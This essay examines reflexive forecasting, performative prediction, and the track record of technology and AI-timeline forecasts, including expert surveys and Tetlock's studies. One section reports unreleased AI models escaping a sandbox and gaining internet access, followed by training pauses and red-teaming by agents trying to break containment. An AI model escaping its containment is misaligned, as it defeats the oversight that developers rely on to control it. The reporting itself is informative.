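Reflexivity is the effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. Popper called it the Oedipus effect, after the legendary king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped fulfil it. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it cannot pay them. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

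People's reactions to a prediction can also make it false. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (Merton, 1936) gives the example of Marx, who predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Merton argued that socialist preaching based on this prediction helped workers to organise, and that their bargaining power then slowed both trends. If so, Marx's forecast was wrong partly because people believed it, and its failure is poor evidence of what would have happened if he had not made it.

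### When can a public forecast come true?

A public forecast can be right even if people react to it and every correction causes another reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon (1954) reached a similar result for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. A published poll may draw voters to the expected winner or rally them to the expected loser. In either case, as long as the voters' reaction has no sudden jumps, there is a forecast that comes true after they have reacted to it.

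Let p be the published forecast of some share, between 0 and 1, and let f(p) be the share that results once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

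Suppose an economist forecasts the share of junior legal jobs that firms will cut over five years. The more alarming her forecast, the more the profession does to save the jobs, so that

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

If she publishes 0.6, firms cut only 0.3, and she looks like an alarmist. The correct forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. When she publishes 0.4, the reaction lowers the original 0.6 by 0.2, leaving 0.4. She can therefore be right if she accounts for the effect of her own forecast.

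The next case has no such solution. Suppose that without government action, AI-assisted cyberattacks will hit 0.7 of a country's hospitals next year. If the official forecast is 0.5 or more, the government bans the tools that attackers use, and the share falls to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the result is 0.7, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because the result is 0.1. Because f(p) jumps at 0.5, it never equals p, so no public forecast is correct, however much the forecaster knows.

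A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would do harm here. She would publish a figure just under 0.5, such as 0.49. There would then be no ban, 70% of hospitals would suffer attacks, and her forecast would be off by 0.21. If she published 0.7, her forecast would be off by 0.6, but the ban would protect most of those hospitals.

She has better options than a single number. She can say that the share will be 0.7 without a ban and 0.1 with one, and each half of that statement remains true whatever the government does. This is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. She may also be unsure how alarmed the government must be before it acts. If the chance of a ban rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6, the expected result between those points is

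0.7 − 0.6 × (p − 0.4)/0.2 = 1.9 − 3p,

which equals p when p is 0.475. A forecast of 0.475 is right on average, though the actual share will still be either 0.7 or 0.1.

Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster publishes the share of depositors expected to withdraw their savings. If the forecast is below 50%, 10% will withdraw, and if it is 50% or higher, 90% will. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if published, so the forecaster decides which one comes true.

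All this assumes that the forecaster knows f. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that she could already predict the outcome correctly in private, and asked only whether publishing the prediction must make it wrong. Their result therefore refutes the claim that reactions make public prediction impossible in principle, but in practice nobody knows how a whole society would react to a forecast about AI.

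### Learning the reaction by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know f can sometimes find the right answer by publishing each result as her next forecast. If the economist publishes 0.6 and sees 0.3, she can publish 0.3 next and see 0.45, then publish 0.45 and see 0.375, then publish 0.375 and see 0.4125. Her distance from 0.4 halves each time.

Machine-learning researchers now study this process under the name of performative prediction, from a paper of that title by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then fits a new model to the new data. Let θ be the settings of the model and D(θ) the pattern of borrowers' behaviour when the bank uses it. At each round the bank chooses the settings θₜ₊₁ that give the smallest average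 loss, or penalty for error, on data from D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues proved that the settings converge to a stable point, where refitting changes nothing, if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the model. The number γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the settings change, so a large γ means one choice of settings is clearly best. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. In words, people must react weakly enough to a new model that each refit needs a smaller correction than the one before.

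For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the legal jobs example, ε is 0.5. If the profession reacted four times as strongly, with f(p) = 1.2 − 2p, a forecast of 0.4 would still be correct, but trial and error would lead away from it. Starting from 0.41, the economist would see 0.38, then 0.44, 0.32 and 0.56. In the hospital case, the result drops by 0.6 between forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5, and the drop is the same however close the two forecasts are, so no finite ε exists.

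A stable model can still lead to bad outcomes. If a bank charges high rates and many borrowers then default, its model may fit the data very well, even though the same borrowers might have repaid at a lower rate. The method also needs many rounds of refitting. A bank can do this every few months, but a society can't do it for the arrival of advanced AI, which happens only once.

### Forecasts about AI that affect AI

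Predictions about AI can be partly self-fulfilling because AI development is so expensive. If investors believe that larger systems will be worth far more, they pay for the data centres needed to build them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors' belief can get a larger system built, but it can't make that system work better than a smaller one.

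Expectations about rivals can have a stronger effect. A laboratory that expects its rivals to press on has a reason to do the same, so a forecast of a race helps to produce one. If every laboratory expected restraint, each would lose less by holding back. As with the bank, either forecast could come true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it wants common standards because it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable ones.

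In the second half of 2026, both companies held back to some extent. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, although The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean stopping. That month, OpenAI again paused training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*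 (2026).

In June, a forecaster could not have predicted any of these decisions by extending curves of AI performance. But the decisions did not hold development back for long. The September pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* noted that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down.

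The calls had become more specific by the start of December. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was the only one of these measures already decided.

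A six-week delay matters to a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, but it matters much less to a forecast for 2060. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate lasted for a year, the company would make two years' progress at the old pace, and losing six weeks entirely would remove only twelve weeks of that progress. So the decisions to slow down so far look small compared with the trend. A law that blocked training above some level of capability could have a far larger effect, and it could come into force abruptly, like the ban in the hospital example.

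OpenAI's pauses followed incidents rather than forecasts, so they are weak examples of a warning that defeats itself. For the same reason, technical knowledge could have helped somewhat to predict them. An engineer who knew how often agents tried to get out of their test environments could have estimated more accurately than an outsider how likely it was that some laboratory would have to stop and repair its defences, even if she couldn't have predicted the month. Anthropic's delay is closer to Merton's case. Amodei said that no particular security incident had caused it, and he had been warning publicly that development was moving too fast.

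Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This objection is sound, but it helps Amodei more than it helps a forecaster, who still has to put odds on choices that Amodei and his rivals may not have made yet.

When people heed a warning, it becomes harder to tell whether the warning was correct. Altman says OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before runs it expects to substantially increase a model's abilities. If the staff conclude that a run would be dangerous and cancel it, nobody will find out whether they were right. Over time, the record will consist almost entirely of runs that someone judged safe.

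### Who benefits from a prediction?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in *Prophecy* (2026), a history of prediction from ancient oracles to AI. She argues that predictions about people are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", a phrase quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*. Forecasting rain doesn't change the weather, but persuading people of a social forecast changes what they do, and rich or powerful people find it easier to persuade others. According to Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, she also holds that predictive systems can reinforce control over people while appearing objective. In a passage reproduced in Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics the perils of ai predictions*, she writes that companies and governments would have less interest in surveilling people if they were not trying to predict their lives.

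Her argument is persuasive for cases like hiring, where an employer rejects applicants because software predicts they will soon leave. The applicants never get to prove the software wrong. Her argument also applies to AI companies' forecasts about work. If a company says its systems will soon replace junior lawyers, law firms may stop hiring juniors and students may choose other careers. The company gains customers, and its forecast starts to come true before its systems can do the job.

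However, a forecast can serve the forecaster's interests and still be accurate. People who sell AI have a motive to exaggerate what it will do, but they have also used systems that nobody else has seen. Anyone who dismissed Anthropic's mathematical claim in August as marketing missed a useful sign of what came in November. Readers can allow for a known bias, especially if they can check the forecaster's earlier predictions.

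Accuracy doesn't fully answer Véliz's objection either, because a self-fulfilling forecast is accurate. The rumour about Merton's bank came true, but it ruined a sound bank. So it helps to ask how much any forecast's truth depends on people believing it. Belief in a forecast hardly affects a finished model's benchmark score next month, but it may greatly affect how many students give up on a legal career.

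Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and he acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. His employer's interests made little difference to whether anyone should accept the proof, because outsiders could run the code through Lean's checker within a day. Readers of a forecast about work in 2060 will have to wait 34 years to check it. Until then, they will have to judge it by the forecaster's reasons, record and interests, and some of them will act on it.

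## How accurate have long-range forecasts of technology and of AI been?

Forecasts for 2060 can't be checked yet, but earlier long-range forecasts can. Many people do this with lists of famous mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote a Boeing engineer who thought nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. Such lists can't show how often forecasters go wrong, because the people who compile them choose forecasts that failed. If experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology in the last century and 9,000 had come true, somebody could still fill a book with failures from the other 1,000. Lists of famous successes are just as biased in the other direction. To estimate a success rate, a researcher has to take every forecast from some source and score them all by the same rule.

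### Marking old forecasts

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) is an unusually convenient source because it lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to long-range forecasting, and the book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute. An evaluation by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, quotes Kahn's biographer calling the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

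In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that his panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the hundred forecasts good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived by the end of the century. He also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including materials, defence and health. About 80% of those in computers and communications were correct.

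The overall result is worse than it sounds, because Kahn and Wiener had called every item very likely. If "very likely" means a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50% every time. In computing, the same 90% forecasts would have scored 0.17, clearly better than saying 50%. But each field contains only eleven innovations on average, so a few generous judgements by the panel could have raised computing's success rate considerably.

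Kahn and Wiener may not have understood computers any better than they understood materials. Kay (1998) pointed out in *the future is not what it used to be* that someone who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living from 1966 onwards would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true even if it arrives in 1980, so someone optimistic about every field would have done well in computing and badly elsewhere. Kay also mentioned automated grocery stores, which engineers could build but shoppers didn't want, so a forecaster could have been right about the technology and still wrong about whether people would use it.

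Older forecasts have a similar record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if each step from capability to social outcome adds uncertainty. But Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. This counts against the view that technical people have an advantage even in forecasting the technology itself. Non-experts may have got their predictions from experts, which would make the two groups similarly accurate, but Wise's results don't show that this happened.

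Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the technology armed forces would have by 2020, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. The forecasts were much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects. However, armies fund much of the technology they use, so when generals believe a forecast, it has a better chance of coming true than a forecast about what consumers will want.

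Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the forecast range had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If that is right, it is a reason to doubt experts' dates for advanced AI, which are mostly based on judgement.

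### One record, several verdicts

The record of individual futurists is more disputed. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn very little from the record, because most old forecasts are too vague to score and few state a probability. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had commissioned a project to score predictions by three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov did fairly well, Robert Heinlein did badly and Arthur C. Clarke was in between. Later that year the programmer Dan Luu scored a longer list of futurists and found most of them wrong far more often than right.

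Differences in marking can easily produce disagreements of this size. For example, a futurist might have made 100 predictions in 1990 about 2010, of which 20 were clearly right, 30 were clearly wrong, 30 were half right or came true a few years late, and 20 were too vague to mark. A lenient marker who credits the half-right and late predictions and leaves out the vague ones would give the futurist 50 out of 80, or 63%. A strict marker who credits only clear successes and counts vague predictions as failures would give 20%. If ten of the clear successes were already obvious in 1990, a marker who also refuses credit for those would give 10%.

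Whether a prediction came true can also depend on how its wording is read. "By 2010, computers will do much of the work of doctors" is true if the work includes keeping records and processing scans, but false if it means diagnosing patients.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to interpret them generously, and they also know what they meant. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked volunteers to assess the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers gave the predictions surprisingly good marks, but Kurzweil's assessment of himself was very inaccurate. He was a fairly capable forecaster, though less accurate than his own marks suggested.

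Some of the disagreement is also about how high a success rate needs to be. A modest one is enough to refute the people Karnofsky was answering, who think that the record of futurists makes long-range forecasting hopeless, but it isn't enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular forecast. A success rate also doesn't mean much without some idea of how hard the questions were, since anyone can get 95% by predicting things that are almost certain to happen. Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems by fixing the wording in advance and asking for probabilities, but they have mostly covered much shorter ranges.

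### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to assess predictions of when AI will match people. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of these gave a date for something like human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

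To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to one year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the middle, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone gave a date only for a slightly weaker or much stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped in predicting dates. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death, so they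 rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

The disagreement among experts is the most solid of these findings. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. So most individual experts will be badly wrong, though the average of their dates may not be.

The comparison with non-experts shows less. With groups this small, the difference between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a substantial real difference. More importantly, Armstrong and Sotala compared how far ahead people placed AI, not how accurate they were, which nobody could measure in 2012 for dates that had not yet arrived. Two groups can have the same spread of dates even if one has better reasons for them, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged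 that experts might still be more accurate.

The 15 failed predictions show that some people were much too optimistic, but they can't show whether excessive optimism is more common than excessive caution. By 2012, a prediction could have failed only by putting AI too early. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2100, for example, could not yet have been proved wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala also gave a general reason to expect inaccurate predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but people making these predictions get no feedback at all, whereas an engineer who estimates next month's benchmark score soon sees the result. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, from progress by insight. Project managers can often predict how long grind will take, but few mathematicians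 try to predict when someone will have the idea that solves a famous problem.

Two cases that Armstrong and colleagues examined in 2014 support the same conclusion. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, were far too optimistic about its progress, although their estimate would have seemed the most reliable at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers resented, was far more accurate about the difficulties. But Armstrong and colleagues chose these predictions because they were famous, so the contrast shows that credentials can mislead but not how often they do.

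### What thousands of researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to many people. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. But the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years, so the same survey can be reported as predicting very different dates.

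AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 the organisers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2023 round covered six publication venues, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

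The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it. They ask other respondents, chosen at random, about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

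| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The organisers published the most recent round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a response rate of about 10%. The organisers said that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences they sample. The surveys therefore show what AI researchers in general believe, and probably leave out many of the people with the most recent technical knowledge.

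The organisers calculate each combined date from three pairs of years and probabilities supplied by each respondent, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps call for judgement.

The averaging can also exaggerate small changes of opinion. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure that the machines will arrive within 20 years, and the other 49 are sure it will take more than a century. The average curve passes 50% within 20 years. If two of the 51 switch to the other view, it won't pass 50% for more than a century. Real answers are more spread out, so their combined date is steadier, but it can still move more than the typical researcher's opinion does.

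### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved only one year earlier. Over roughly the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, and in the latest round it moved another five. Researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

A forecaster who has already allowed for the progress she expects should be about as likely to move her date later as earlier. If her dates keep moving in one direction, she is probably reacting too slowly. But most of the change in these forecasts came in a single jump, which the new systems of 2023 may well have justified.

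The earlier changes in the forecasts were also less consistent than the later ones. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks barely changed, but the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again in a separate study. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, away from the later consensus, though the group was small.

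### The same event, seventy years apart

The gap between the table's two columns of dates is harder to explain. In every round, respondents have put full automation of labour between 56 and 104 years after high-level machine intelligence. Yet it should come no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the first round's two questions as logically equivalent in wording.

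Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before asking about all occupations, the organisers ask about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then ask for an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind respondents how difficult they are to automate. Some respondents may also be estimating when employers will replace everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. If so, part of the gap is a real difference between two events. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the 2023 dates will be wrong by more than 34 years, whenever the event happens.

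The wording of the question also changed forecasts of exactly the same event. In 2023 the organisers asked half the respondents to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible in fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Forecasts from people who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities.

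Someone who knows that a train leaves at 9.15 will give consistent answers whether a friend asks when it leaves or how likely it is to have left by nine. AI researchers plainly don't know the arrival date of human-level AI in this way. Many of them probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, using cues from the question. Surveying more researchers doesn't solve the problem, because the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so the effect doesn't average out.

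Answers about risk may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers might be less affected because they are more used to working with numbers.

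Framing effects make the surveys' dates unreliable, but comparing rounds that use the same wording is much safer. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. The date for all occupations also moved earlier. So it is fairly clear that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, even though the 2047 date deserves little trust.

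### An early test

A few of the survey's narrower questions can already be checked. In 2023 the organisers also asked about 39 tasks, and respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. They expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take the longest, and gave it a 50% chance by 2050. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier.

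Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, three years after the survey. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem as an example of one where nobody could sensibly predict the date of a solution, and they thought its age suggested that a solution wasn't close.

This result suggests that the forecast was substantially wrong, though it may not strictly settle the survey question, because a mathematician worked with the AI system and the prize's formal requirements remain unmet. The question was purely about capability, where AI researchers ought to have an advantage. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year.

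But it is only one task out of 39, and checking a 2050 forecast in 2026 can show that it was too slow but not that it was too fast. Armstrong and Sotala's failed forecasts had the opposite bias. The 2016 survey offers a fairer test because its respondents expected 20 of their 32 milestones within ten years. Those are now due, so a reviewer could count both late and early arrivals.

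## Do experts forecast better than generalists, simple models and AI systems?

AI researchers' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive deserve little trust, but they could still be better than anyone else's. Testing this requires asking experts and other people the same questions and comparing how accurate their forecasts are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this with political forecasts in the 1980s, and many later comparisons build on his work.

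### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made about 28,000 forecasts, according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007). A typical question had three possible answers. A set of notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock compared the experts' results with those of an imaginary dart-throwing chimpanzee, which amounts to giving each answer a one-third chance.

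Tetlock's book is famous for the claim that a chimpanzee guessing at random would forecast better than the experts. The journalist Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock, wrote that the experts picked the right answer less than a third of the time and that a chimpanzee would have beaten most of them. The online magazine Cato Unbound gives a milder summary, saying that the average expert did slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same.

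In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees. The book also had no data on forecasts beyond five years, though people cite it as proof that such forecasts are futile.

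Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. On a scale reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, where higher is better, the hedgehogs scored −0.025, random guessing (the "chimpanzee") −0.01 and the foxes 0.015. Extrapolating from each case's own past scored 0.025 to 0.035, and a more complex statistical model scored 0.07. Two models that used base rates from the recent past did no better than the hedgehogs, so a poorly chosen base rate can be worse than guessing.

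Overconfidence alone can make a knowledgeable person score worse than a chimpanzee. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and an expert's favourite is right half the time, but she always gives it 80% and the other two 10% each. Her score is the sum of the squared errors on all three answers, so lower is better. She scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, an average of 0.76. The chimpanzee gives each answer one third and always scores 0.67. If she had given her favourite 50% and the others 25% each, she would have averaged 0.625 and beaten the chimpanzee.

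According to the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison with a chimpanzee guessing at random is too harsh on experts. The questions were hard, and each offered only a few sensible answers, so random guessing could not produce absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without expertise, did very badly, so experts did know more than the uninformed. But the review points out that simple extrapolation is a fairer benchmark than either chimpanzees or students, and the experts did poorly against it.

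### Crowds and individuals

Tetlock later helped to run forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies that identified superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range probability forecasts. Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the studies in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the public and simple models. They found surprisingly little evidence that top forecasters beat experts, although many people had concluded that they beat even experts with secret information.

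The best-known comparison, from 2013 and 2014, is flawed because it combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The tournament team used an algorithm designed to get the most accuracy from its forecasters' answers. The intelligence analysts traded in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, acknowledges in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

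The method of combination can matter more than who is forecasting. If an event has probability q, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

Suppose q is 0.7, and each forecaster says either 0.5 or 0.9 at random. Each one scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 on average, no better than someone who always says 50%. If ten of them make independent errors, averaging their forecasts lowers the expected score to 0.21 + 0.004 = 0.214. The average then looks much more skilful than a lone analyst who is exactly as good as each of the ten. A fair test has to compare individuals with individuals, or crowds with crowds whose forecasts were combined in the same way.

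### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock and colleagues made such a comparison over 25 years, using questions Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997. In both years he asked how likely each country on a list was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes, including successful secessions. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four answered in 1997, including eleven specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in secession, civil war or border disputes.

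The specialists in nuclear weapons forecast proliferation clearly better than the non-specialists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively. Always giving the overall base rate would have scored about 0.077, so the specialists cut that error by more than half and the non-specialists by about a quarter. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores were about a quarter lower than the base rate's.

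The 25-year forecasts for particular countries show where the advantage came from. The three countries that went nuclear were India, Pakistan and North Korea.

| Country | Went nuclear? | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
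| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

These figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the researchers' reply to commentaries on their paper. They also took random pairs of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, and calculated how often the first had received the higher forecast. Guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. Specialists did so 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25 years, while non-specialists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% at five years to 75% at 25 for both groups.

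This is direct evidence that expertise can help forecast events decades away, but only on some questions. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain materials, money and skills to build a bomb, and its leaders need a reason to want one, so a specialist can check a fairly short list of conditions. But borders change for many local reasons, and someone who knows Sudan well may know little about Ukraine. Treisman adds that expertise helps most with moderately regular processes, because anyone can predict a very regular process and nobody can predict a very irregular one.

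Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that non-specialists relied too much on a single theory, that threatened countries arm themselves. This would explain why they overestimated the risk from Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But the specialists were slightly less accurate than the non-specialists on Iran, and if every case had been as hard to forecast, their knowledge would have given them almost no advantage.

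The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the statistical tests treat forecasts about the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters were rushed, spending about a minute on each country. They also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. Still, the result is a counterexample to Wise's study of older technology forecasts, which found no benefit from expertise in the particular subject.

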